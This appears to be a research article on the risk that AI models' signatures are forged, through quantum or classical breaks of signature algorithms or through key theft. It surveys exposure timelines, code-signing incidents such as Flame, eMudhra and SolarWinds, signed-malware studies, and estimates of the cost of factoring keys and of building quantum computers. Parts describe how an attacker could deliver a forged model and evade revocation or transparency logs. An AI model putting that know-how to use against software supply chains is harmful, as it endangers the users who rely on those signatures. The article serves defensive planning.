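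The NIST draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) describes a "legacy use" status for algorithms that people may no longer sign with but whose signatures they may still need to check. Under the draft, software should by default trust a file with such a signature no more than an unsigned one. It may make an exception if, for instance, local log files show that the signature existed before the algorithm lost its approval, though the risk then depends on how well those log files are protected.

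Sigstore's verifier takes the date from the log's signed timestamp instead of trusting the signer, which is an improvement as long as the log's key remains secure. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log's operator could fake timestamps over short periods, though not easily over long ones. Once the log's signature algorithm is broken, an outsider could fake them too.

Sigstore's administrators can also mark a key as compromised from a certain moment, so that earlier signatures remain valid. This works if they know when the key was stolen. If an attacker derived the key in secret, the administrators may never learn when, and the timestamps that separate earlier signatures from later ones may come from keys that have also been broken. A timestamp made before the break, with an algorithm that is still secure, would prove that a signature predates the break.

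### Does an attacker need to harvest anything?

In *AI Supply Chain Security*, Campbell (2026), an independent researcher, uses the term "harvest-now, forge-later" for threats in which adversaries collect signed models today and make counterfeits once they have a large quantum computer. Campbell argues that models in defence, healthcare and transport may still be in service after such a computer arrives, but that their signatures will not stay reliable that long. Campbell also argues that public guidance on the quantum transition has concentrated on secrecy. The NIST draft by Moody and colleagues fits that description because it gives the recording of encrypted data as one of the main reasons for urgency.

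Dahme used the term for signed records of training data before Campbell presented it as new. Dahme's paper shows how an attacker can corrupt an acoustic vehicle classifier by changing 48 labels.

The warning is sound, but the word "harvest" is misleading. An eavesdropper can read old messages only if he recorded them at the time, whereas an attacker who wants to forge a signature needs the public key, which the laboratory publishes. Old signed models might help him make a convincing imitation, but he doesn't need them to derive the private key. He also doesn't need to save the public key today in case it disappears from the web, because any verifier he could usefully deceive in 2035 will still have a way to recognise it. Some devices store only a hash of the public key and receive the key with each update, in which case he can get it from one ordinary update.

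The 2025 inventory *Mapping Quantum Threats* lists forgery separately from the recording of encrypted traffic and describes it without a harvesting step. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, prefers the term "trust now, forge later", which emphasizes continued trust. In *Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)* he argues that forgery could be the worse of the two threats. An attacker who wants to read recorded traffic has to spend time and energy on each decryption, whereas one well-chosen signing key could let them send malicious updates to every device that accepts it. Ivezic expects the effect on signatures to feel abrupt. That is plausible for industrial equipment, which he says often runs for 15 to 30 years or more, but verifiers that have already stopped accepting the key won't be affected.

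Campbell bases the risk on how long a model is in use, and suggests that short-lived models outside regulated fields may not need post-quantum signatures. Suppose a company replaces its model every six months but signs each version with the same key, which its customers' software accepts for ten years. Each model is retired before a quantum computer arrives, but customers remain exposed for the full ten years because an attacker could forge a signature on a new model. The exemption is safe only if the customers' software stops accepting the key when the model is retired.

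Campbell's remedies have three parts:

- A signed list of a model's ingredients would cover the training data, the parent models, the fine-tuning, the training environment and the packaging.
- A signing process would attach an ECDSA signature and an ML-DSA signature to each model, with SLH-DSA for records that must last for decades.
- A five-level scale would let organisations grade themselves by their weakest area, so that good paperwork could not hide poor cryptography.

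Campbell estimates that the signatures and certificates would add about 11.8 kilobytes to a model of any size, which is less than 0.003 per cent of a 440-megabyte model. Checking the ML-DSA signature takes about 54 microseconds, far less than hashing a large file.

The double signature has a weakness during the changeover. Campbell defines it as requiring both signatures to pass, but lets older verifiers check only the ECDSA signature. An attacker who has broken ECDSA could forge signatures that all of those older verifiers would accept. Even if the laboratory adopted the whole scheme, a hospital with old software could remain as exposed as before.

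Nobody has yet tested the proposal in operation. Campbell derived it from 54 standards, policy documents, papers and incident reports. The planned tests involve building a working version, trying the list of ingredients on public models and putting the scale to a panel of experts. The warning about forgery doesn't depend on those tests, because it follows from what an attacker can do with a derived key. Only the tests can show whether organisations could fill in and use such detailed records.

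### How long the exposure lasts

Mosca's inequality, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca, is a common way to judge how urgently encryption needs to change. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to migrate to new algorithms, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old ones. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

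The inequality carries over to signatures with one change. Let *x* now be the number of years for which verifiers go on accepting the old key after the signer has migrated. There is exposure when

*x* + *y* > *z*,

and it lasts for *x* + *y* − *z* years.

Take a purely hypothetical case, in which none of the numbers is a forecast. A laboratory needs 3 years to move to a post-quantum signature, and the slowest of its customers go on accepting the old key for another 10. A break comes in year 8. The last verifier drops the key in year 13, so forgers have 5 years in which to use it. Changing one number at a time gives:

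| Case | Migration (*y*) | Continued trust (*x*) | Break (*z*) | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| The laboratory migrates faster | 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Customers drop the key sooner | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| The break comes earlier | 3 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

Even if the laboratory migrated overnight, its customers would still be exposed for 2 years, because it must also get the old key out of their verifiers. A hospital that accepts old signatures based on their stated date still trusts the key, even if its policy calls the algorithm retired, because an attacker can backdate a forged signature.

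In practice, *x* can be large. *Compressed verification for post-quantum signatures with long-term public keys* (2025) gives a lifetime of 20 to 30 years for root certificates, which serve as trust anchors, and a decade or more for keys that sign software for connected devices. For *y*, Moody and colleagues write that a new algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use. Simply adding these figures together would be wrong, because the second describes whole industries and a single laboratory can move faster. Also, a root certificate's lifetime runs from the day of issue, so part of it has usually passed already.

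Signatures also have one advantage over secrets under the inequality, because a hospital can shorten its exposure by deleting a key, while nobody can shorten the time for which a patient's records need to stay private. In the starting case, a hospital that heard of the break after a year and removed the key at once would be exposed for one year instead of five. This works only if the hospital hears of the break and has a verifier it can change.

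### Getting the forged file to the victim

During those years, the forger must still get the false model to the hospital, because even with a valid signature it does no harm on the forger's own disk. Several ordinary safeguards make this harder, but some of them depend on the same algorithms as the signature.

The hospital normally downloads models over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS relies on certificates to show that the hospital has reached the real hub, and Moody and colleagues say both TLS and the certificate system need post-quantum replacements. An attacker who can derive the hub's key, or the key of a certificate authority above it, could impersonate the hub, but he would also have to redirect or intercept the hospital's traffic. That is feasible for some governments and network operators but not for every attacker. If he instead gets into the publisher's account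 on the hub, perhaps with a leaked access token, he can upload the false model there, and the hospital will download it from the real hub over a secure connection.

An attacker who has derived a certificate authority's key could also undermine revocation, the usual way to withdraw a bad certificate. Authorities sign the lists of revoked certificates, so the attacker could sign a list that omits his own.

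A transparency log gives more protection because the hashes that link its entries do not depend on elliptic curves, so a forger still can't change an old entry without detection. If he submits the false model to the public log, the laboratory can spot it there. He could instead forge the log's signature on his own root and show it only to the hospital, which would discover the forgery if it compared that root with the one others see. Sigstore therefore advises verifiers to heed warnings from monitors that compare copies of the log, and says that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs.

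A pinned hash gives the firmest protection. The hospital records the SHA-256 hash of a model it has already checked and afterwards loads only a file with that hash. This check doesn't use a signature, so a derived key doesn't help the attacker. He would need a second preimage, unless he helped create the original file and prepared a collision beforehand. The hospital must also keep its list of hashes where an intruder can't edit it. It can't pin the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rely on a signature for every new release and update.

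## Past code-signing failures and what they show

Attackers have got unauthorized software past signature checks many times. Usually they stole a private key or broke into the system that used it, without attacking the cryptography. Less often, they exploited a flaw in the cryptography or its implementation, and those cases are the closest precedents for a future cryptographic break.

### Broken algorithms and short keys

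In May 2012, researchers disclosed Flame, an espionage program that had been running for at least two years, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread through office networks by posing as a Windows update. Windows accepted the fake update because its signature chained to one of Microsoft's own trust anchors (Microsoft, 2012).

The weak point was a minor service that let businesses license remote desktop connections. Microsoft admitted that the service used an older algorithm and issued certificates that could also sign code (Redmond Magazine, 2012). The algorithm was the hash function MD5, and the attackers used a collision to forge a certificate that matched the signature on a genuine one. Microsoft explained that versions of Windows before Vista would have accepted the attackers' code without a collision, but Vista and later versions would not.

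Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and in late 2008 another group used one to create a false certificate authority. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft 'Oversight' Helped Flame Spread*, Microsoft knew about this research but left MD5 in the licensing service. Cryptographers who examined Flame's false certificate found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, and thought work on it might have begun before June 2009.

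Microsoft issued an emergency patch within a week of Flame's exposure, withdrawing trust from the licensing authorities on every supported version of Windows. It also planned to strengthen Windows Update, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company would wait until most customers had installed the first patch. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates more generally in 2013.

The hash function SHA-1 has a better record, with no publicly known case of anyone using a SHA-1 collision to pass off false software. In 2005, cryptographers described a way to find collisions faster than by brute force. The first public collision came in February 2017, when researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated the more flexible kind of collision that a certificate forger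 needs, and estimated that another would cost about $45,000 in rented hardware.

The most exposed users had stopped using SHA-1 by the time of the first collision. According to the PKI Consortium, an industry group, public certificate authorities were due to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites on 1 January 2016. That was more than a year before the collision but nearly 11 years after the warning. Other uses have lasted longer, and NIST has given US government agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 entirely.

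Texas Instruments signed the operating systems for its graphing calculators with 512-bit RSA keys, a length that researchers had first factored in 1999. The calculators accepted only operating systems that the company had signed. In 2009 a hobbyist factored the key for one model in about 73 days on a home computer. Other hobbyists then pooled their machines and factored the remaining keys within weeks. Texas Instruments sent legal demands to websites that published the results, but it couldn't change the public keys in calculators it had already sold.

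This did little harm because the hobbyists wanted to run their own software on their own calculators. It is still the clearest public example of people deriving a manufacturer's private signing key from its public key by solving the underlying mathematical problem.

Criminals may also have factored signing keys. In November 2011 browser makers withdrew trust from DigiCert Sdn. Bhd., a Malaysian authority unrelated to the American company DigiCert, after it issued 22 certificates with 512-bit keys. Attackers had used two of the certificates to sign malware. The Dutch security company Fox-IT thought that the attackers had factored the keys, but attackers who had stolen the keys would have left the same evidence.

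### Sound algorithms, faulty keys and verifiers

The algorithms held up in the next group of cases, but mistakes in the surrounding software made signatures forgeable anyway.

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, shipped a faulty key generator from September 2006 to May 2008. A developer had removed some code that supplied randomness, which left only about 32,000 possible keys for each key type and length. The fault also reached Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian. Debian published a corrected generator together with its warning, but owners still had to find and replace the weak keys they had already made. In 2015 a researcher still found such keys in GitHub accounts.

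Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software that Sony had signed with ECDSA. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a secret number that should be different for every signature, which exposed the private key. Sony sued several of the people involved and released new firmware in 2011 that worked around the exposed keys. Owners who declined the update could still run any software they wanted.

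The ROCA flaw affected RSA keys made by chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips' software chose primes with a hidden pattern, so an outsider could compute some private keys far faster than by ordinary factoring. A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported the flaw to Infineon in February 2017 and disclosed it publicly in October. The flaw had existed since at least 2012, and the chips had passed formal security certification.

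Estonia had about 760,000 national identity cards with these chips, which people used to sign contracts and official documents. In early November 2017, it suspended the cards' certificates and let holders update their cards online to use elliptic curves instead of RSA. The repair was quick compared with the other cases in this section because the cards already supported another algorithm and could accept an update.

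A faulty verifier can do as much damage as a weak key. Mozilla's *RSA Signature Forgery in NSS* (2014) describes a flaw that let attackers forge RSA certificates. The flaw was in NSS, Mozilla's library that checks certificates for Firefox and other programs. Longer RSA keys would not have helped, because the error was in how the library checked signatures. The fix had to reach every program that used the library.

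The worst recent case of this kind came to light in October 2026. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority trusted by the main browsers and operating systems, had been using private keys that were numbers below 256, including the number 4. Security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight affected keys on his laptop in less than a second, and an AI agent later did the same from a single prompt, according to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*.

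The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) traces the fault to 30 April 2025, when eMudhra generated 16 keys in hardware security modules, devices built to keep private keys from leaving. The company wrote a script to move the keys to another maker's modules, but one line cut eight of the keys to a single byte. The shortened keys had almost the same labels as the originals, and eMudhra mistakenly sent them for certification.

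Six of the eight authorities could issue certificates for websites, and the other two could issue them for software. Anyone who noticed the fault could have issued code-signing certificates in any name.

eMudhra missed an early sign. In June 2025 a competitor, Sectigo, reported that some of its revocation lists failed verification, as an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker (2025) describes. eMudhra had signed the lists with keys that didn't match the certificates. It fixed the mismatch by signing them again with the matching keys, which were the weak ones. After that the lists verified, and the certificates went through two audit cycles without anyone noticing.

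The keys had been publicly accessible for nearly 18 months when a researcher alerted the browser makers. Chrome and Firefox blocked them within hours, and Apple and Microsoft followed over the next few days.

Other verifiers took longer. Programs written in the Go language do not check for revocation at all, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026), so the Go team had to build the block into a new release. Each program stayed exposed until its developers rebuilt it. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) shows that the company was still tracking how much of the internet remained unprotected on 30 October.

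eMudhra told the public that none of the eight authorities had issued certificates to customers, and India's computer emergency team saw no malicious use in the first days. Nobody knows whether anyone used the keys before October. The company left the market for website certificates. In November it also revoked the eight authorities whose keys the script had left at full length, because those keys had passed through an ordinary computer's memory. It had earlier called them unaffected.

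### Stolen keys and tampered builds

Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-known case of key theft. Its makers signed some of its components with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows treated the components as ordinary drivers. One of the signed drivers dated from January 2010, but a security company didn't notice Stuxnet until June, and the certificate authority revoked both certificates in July.

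Expired code-signing certificates can still be useful to attackers. In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them in order to support old hardware. Within days, other criminals were using them to sign malware.

A leak of firmware keys is harder to repair. In May 2023, a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that they included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before anything else runs, and it checks the signing key against a hash that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. MSI can't change that hash in the machines it has sold.

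In July 2024, Binarly reported a case it named PKfail. Hundreds of computer models, from makers including Acer, Dell and Gigabyte, had shipped with a test key as the trust anchor for Secure Boot, the mechanism that controls which software can start a computer. The supplier had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST", evidently expecting each manufacturer to replace it. Someone had since posted the private half of the key online. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012, and fixing the problem required new firmware for each model.

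Attackers can sometimes defeat code signing without a signing key. *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described an attack on diplomatic networks in Central Asia. The attackers, who already had administrator access, used genuinely signed startup files that could get around Secure Boot. The computers had current patches but lacked the revocations that would have blocked those files.

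Storm-0558, a group Microsoft links to China, used a stolen key to sign login tokens rather than software. From May 2023 it read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. State Department staff noticed odd activity in their logs about a month later. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a fault in its verifiers made them accept the key for business accounts too. In 2024 a US government review board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

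In other cases, attackers got a company to sign their malware without stealing its key. In the ShadowHammer attack, between June and November 2018, customers of the computer maker ASUS received a doctored update tool from ASUS's own servers, with a valid ASUS signature. The security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 and estimated that it might have reached over a million computers, although the attackers were targeting only about 600. ASUS published a fixed version in March.

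The attack on SolarWinds did more damage. Intruders planted code in the system that built Orion, the company's network management software. SolarWinds signed the infected updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them from March 2020. The attackers then targeted a smaller number of those customers for further intrusion, including nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a breach of its own systems. Customers who checked the signature could correctly confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but could not detect the planted code that way.

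In November 2026, attackers reached a Russian developer's build and code-signing servers, according to The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026), though nobody had confirmed a malicious release.

A criminal can also obtain a signature by lying to the certificate authority. The group that Microsoft (2026) calls Fox Tempest sold signing as a service. It created over a thousand short-lived certificates through Microsoft's signing platform, very likely with the stolen identities of people in the United States and Canada. Customers paid between $5,000 and $9,000 (The Hacker News, 2026), and their malware then passed as programs such as Microsoft Teams. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026.

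### Cases at AI companies

Two incidents in the spring of 2026 exposed OpenAI's signing keys. On 31 March, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. An automated workflow used in signing OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran it. The workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop and three other programs.

OpenAI judged from the timing that the malicious code probably did not obtain its signing certificate (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026). It treated the certificate as compromised anyway, but did not revoke it until 8 May because revocation could stop people from installing or first opening genuine copies of its programs. In the meantime, OpenAI and Apple blocked the old certificate from new notarization, Apple's separate approval process for Mac software. A Mac would therefore refuse a newly forged application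 by default, even though its signature verified.

Three days after that revocation, on 11 May, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud began spreading through TanStack, another set of programming libraries. It infected two OpenAI employees' devices and gave the attackers access to some of the company's source code repositories, which contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists the Windows, macOS, iOS and Android keys as affected. OpenAI had to replace its Mac certificate for the second time in about two months, and gave users until 12 June to update. It had started introducing stricter controls after the Axios incident, but these two devices didn't have them yet.

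OpenAI reported no sign in either case that anyone had signed malware in its name. These are the company's own findings, made with an outside forensics firm. The cases do show that a large AI developer took about a month each time to retire a signing certificate without cutting off its users, when it knew about the theft and had Apple's help.

The worm also infected packages published by the French AI company Mistral AI. It reached more than 170 packages across all publishers, according to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. The attackers had taken over the real build process, so the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. A user who required packages to come from the expected builder would have accepted them.

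SLSA argues that a build platform with stricter separation between jobs would have stopped this attack. It also points out that the two build runs that released the packages had failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and, according to InfoQ (2026), learned of the compromise from outside researchers.

The Mistral packages and OpenAI's applications were ordinary software. No public case involves a forged or stolen signature on model weights. This absence is weak evidence that weights are safe, because an attacker can often pass off a doctored model without any signature.

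### Counting signed malware

Individual cases become public because they are large or embarrassing, so several research groups have tried to count abuse more systematically. An early attempt, *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015), examined Windows code signing and found that most of the abuse involved unwanted software such as adware. Outright malware made up only 5 to 12 per cent of cases.

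In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found 325 signed malware samples, 189 of which had valid signatures made with a total of 111 certificates. They concluded that attackers had stolen the publisher's key in about two thirds of the 111 cases. In most of the others, the attackers had obtained a certificate by posing as a real company or setting up a shell company.

Certificate authorities had not revoked two thirds of the compromised certificates, according to the slides for a follow-up study, *The Broken Shield* (2018). Revocation often failed even when authorities used it. Because timestamped signatures remain valid after their certificates expire, an authority has to date the revocation before the first malicious signature. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) showed that authorities sometimes chose too late a date, which left the malware's signatures valid. Some revocations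 also never reached the computers that needed them.

In 2019, the security company Chronicle counted 3,815 signed malware samples uploaded to a scanning service over one year, according to Duo. Chronicle excluded borderline cases and samples that fewer than 15 antivirus programs had flagged, so the true number was probably higher.

The largest study so far is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. They collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files, more than half of them adware and other unwanted programs. About 40 per cent had signatures that didn't match the file or that Windows couldn't read, often because somebody had copied a signature from another program. Those normally trigger a warning. More worrying are the 1.9 million files with certificates from publicly trusted authorities:

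| How the attacker got the signature | Certificates | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the publisher's key or used its signing machine | 284 | 21,991 |
| Used a real person's or company's identity | 193 | 3,070 |
| Invented an identity | 125 | 1,480 |
| Unknown | 22,650 | 1,887,730 |

Key theft accounts for a little under half of the 602 certificates with a known cause, but more than four fifths of the files signed with them. The two kinds of identity fraud account for the rest. But the researchers could assign a cause to fewer than 3 per cent of all the certificates they studied. They relied partly on the reasons authorities publish when they revoke a certificate, and authorities can only give a reason for abuse they have noticed.

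Zhao and colleagues found that certificate authorities had revoked 17.56 per cent of the certificates that had signed malware. That is a lower share than in the 2017 study, but the two samples are too different to show that revocation has become worse. Since 2020 authorities have given a specific reason for nearly half of revocations, which is an improvement. The researchers describe "ghost certificates", which an authority can no longer revoke because the certificates it used to sign its revocation notices are no longer valid. They also found 315 pieces of malware whose makers held several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, which helped them evade revocation.

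If authorities fail to withdraw most of the certificates known to have signed malware, they are unlikely to promptly withdraw every certificate that uses an algorithm once that algorithm is broken.

### Key theft and cryptographic failure compared

Key theft and fraud have caused far more known incidents than cryptographic breaks. They are also cheap. Fox Tempest's customers needed a few thousand dollars, whereas Flame's makers had to do original research in cryptography. Even after a cryptographic break, many criminals would probably keep stealing keys while the new attack remained expensive or secret. A developer that moved to post-quantum signatures but left its signing keys in a source code repository would still be exposed to key theft, the more common problem.

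The number of incidents is a poor guide to how far a single failure can spread, though. The thieves who took Realtek's key could sign only as Realtek until they broke into JMicron or found somebody who had. By contrast, one mistake in Debian's key generator exposed keys at otherwise unrelated organisations, and ROCA exposed the identity cards of most of a country. A mathematical break would affect more keys still, because it would expose every key of the same type, including those whose owners had made no mistake.

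The repair after a cryptographic break would also differ from the repair after a key theft. After a theft, the publisher generates a new key, and the verifiers can keep their existing software. After a break, a new key of the same type would be as weak as the old one, so the verifiers would have to be updated to support a new algorithm. Estonia made this change in a few months, with one issuer and cards that could accept it, but Texas Instruments had no way to make it.

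Publishers have been slow to act even on public warnings:

| What was weak | Published warning | Still in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-bit RSA keys | First factored in 1999 | Texas Instruments calculators, 2009 | 10 years |
| MD5 | First collisions in 2004 | Microsoft's licensing service, 2012 | 8 years |
| SHA-1 | Faster collision attack described in 2005 | New website certificates until the end of 2015 | Nearly 11 years |

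Microsoft was very well placed to know about MD5's weaknesses, yet it overlooked a licensing service that few people thought of as part of code signing. An AI developer is likely to have similar oversights, such as an old test certificate or a forgotten update tool. The SHA-1 case is more encouraging. Moving away from SHA-1 took about as long, but the main users had moved before the public collision because cryptographers had given them more than a decade's notice. Users would get no such notice of a sudden break, or of one that its discoverer kept secret.

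The record also leaves out forgeries that nobody detected, and nobody can estimate how many there were. Investigators could mistake a forgery for key theft. If they found malware signed with a company's real key, they would look for a break-in. If they found no trace of one, they might well assume that the thieves had covered their tracks. The Malaysian certificates left doubt about whether attackers had stolen the keys or computed them. Microsoft's failure to explain how Storm-0558 got its key shows that an investigation can end without an answer, though it doesn't suggest that the group computed the key.

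The figures from Zhao and colleagues can't show how rare cryptographic forgery is. The researchers classify a certificate as stolen when the attacker had the publisher's private key, so a private key derived from the public key would count as theft. They also deliberately exclude hash collisions, because these became largely impractical once Microsoft dropped MD5.

Researchers found the Flame malware and then wondered why Windows trusted it. On close inspection, Microsoft noticed irregularities in the forged certificate, such as missing fields that real Microsoft certificates always had. A forger who derived the private key could produce a certificate with every field in place.

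## How secure the signature algorithms in use now are

Nobody has publicly derived a properly generated 2,048-bit RSA private key, or a private key on a 256-bit elliptic curve, from its public key. Until recently, that was a good guide to how safe such keys were, because the academic researchers who attacked them usually published their findings. But in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and would keep their methods secret.

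### Factoring records

Researchers gauge the strength of RSA with the RSA numbers, a set of factoring challenges that the company RSA Security published in 1991 (Scientific American). The largest one factored was 829 bits long from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

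Lu used his company's coding agent, Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Lu can't have tried random primes until one divided the number, as Scientific American presumed before that account, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length.

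Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to running roughly 1,100 GPUs continuously for ten days. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about half a million dollars. Weis judged that many organisations with GPU fleets in data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys.

A standard formula for the best published factoring method supports him. For a number *n*, the work grows roughly in proportion to

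exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)).

The table scales this from Weis's 30 GPU-years. The last column gives each key's strength in bits.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | 4.5 | 72 bits |
| 862 bits | 0.4 | 12 | 74 bits |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | 75 bits |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | 80 bits |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 110 bits |
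| 3,072 bits | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 132 bits |

Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, also puts an 862-bit key at 74 bits, and the anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same ratio for RSA-2048. These figures are rough, partly because they leave out memory, which becomes a serious obstacle for larger numbers.

A company with 10,000 GPUs could factor a 1,024-bit key in about a month. A 2,048-bit key would take ten million GPUs 100,000 years, or a century if the software were a thousand times faster. Going from 829 to 896 bits took six and a half years, though it required less than seven times as much work. Lu's and Weis's agents sped up a known method, but breaking RSA-2048 on conventional computers would require a much better one.

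AI agents have also started to improve the methods of attack. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

The forgery attack does not require the private key. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described this attack as practical against 1,024-bit keys and reported that 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys also look weaker than before in some uses. But Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, notes that the attack concerns "textbook" RSA, which skips the standard steps of hashing and padding a message before signing it. Ferreira names privacy services run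 by Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets. Ordinary tools for signing code and models hash and pad messages, so the attack does not directly apply to them.

None of these results applies to ECDSA or EdDSA, so the published estimate of 128 bits of security for a 256-bit curve is unchanged. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because nobody has published a shortcut for breaking them comparable to the one for factoring.

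### The quantum computer an attacker would need

A quantum computer could break both families with Shor's algorithm. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are prone to errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Researchers usually estimate the size of the machine an attacker would need in physical qubits, and commonly assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong.

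In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, published a design that would use fewer than a million qubits and finish within a week. The company Iceberg Quantum reduced the estimate to below 100,000 in February 2026, but its design needs connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

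Estimates for elliptic curves have fallen as well. Mark Webber and colleagues calculated in 2022 that breaking the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin within a day would take 13 million qubits. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that it would take fewer than 500,000 qubits and only minutes. They withheld the design but published a mathematical proof that they had it. At about the same time, researchers from Caltech and the company Oratomic proposed a machine made of individually trapped atoms. They estimated that with 26,000 atoms it could derive a key on P-256, the default curve for signing models, in a few days.

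| Published | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA-2048 | About 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Several weeks |
| 2022 | 256-bit curve | 13 million | A day |
| March 2026 (Google) | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| March 2026 (trapped atoms) | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days |

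The rows assume different hardware, so the smallest number doesn't necessarily describe the easiest machine to build. Machines that use atoms, for example, run much more slowly than Google's superconducting circuits. The atom team described a version with about 10,000 qubits, and a critic objected that it would need 117 years to factor RSA-2048. The team replied that this was one extreme of a range of trade-offs, and that it had stated that RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long to break as the elliptic curve.

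A slow computer may be good enough for forging signatures. If verifiers accept a trust anchor for 20 years, an attacker could take several months to break its key and still have years to use it. By contrast, a message that is useful only this week is safe from a computer that needs a month to decrypt it.

The estimates also show that a quantum computer would probably break elliptic curves before RSA. Designers chose key lengths to resist conventional attacks, and an elliptic curve needs only 256 bits for that. Shor's algorithm needs fewer qubits and steps to break the shorter key. Lengthening the key adds little protection against a quantum computer. By the formula above, going from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 makes conventional factoring about four million times harder. A quantum computer would need only three or four times as many operations, because the number grows roughly with the cube of the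 key length.

### Existing machines and forecasts

No existing quantum computer comes close to these requirements. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. By the spring of 2026, researchers had computed with arrays of hundreds of atoms and had held more than 6,000 in place without computing on all of them. Even if the atom design works as described, it would need 26,000 qubits, some 50 to 100 times as many as the atoms researchers had computed with, and would have to run for days with constant error correction.

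*Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware. Gidney disputes even that result because the experimenters used knowledge of the answer to simplify the calculation. Such a low record offers limited reassurance, because most of the work is building reliable logical qubits, and a team with enough of them could move from tiny numbers to real keys fairly quickly.

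Company plans suggest that quantum computers could break current signatures in the 2030s. In 2025 IBM published a plan for a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 logical qubits, able to run a billion operations, from 2033. Google's design for attacking the 256-bit curve needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations, so the 2033 machine could in theory run it. Hardware is often delayed, but attack designs have also improved without any new hardware. The published hardware requirement for breaking RSA-2048 fell by a factor of 10,000 between 2012 and 2026.

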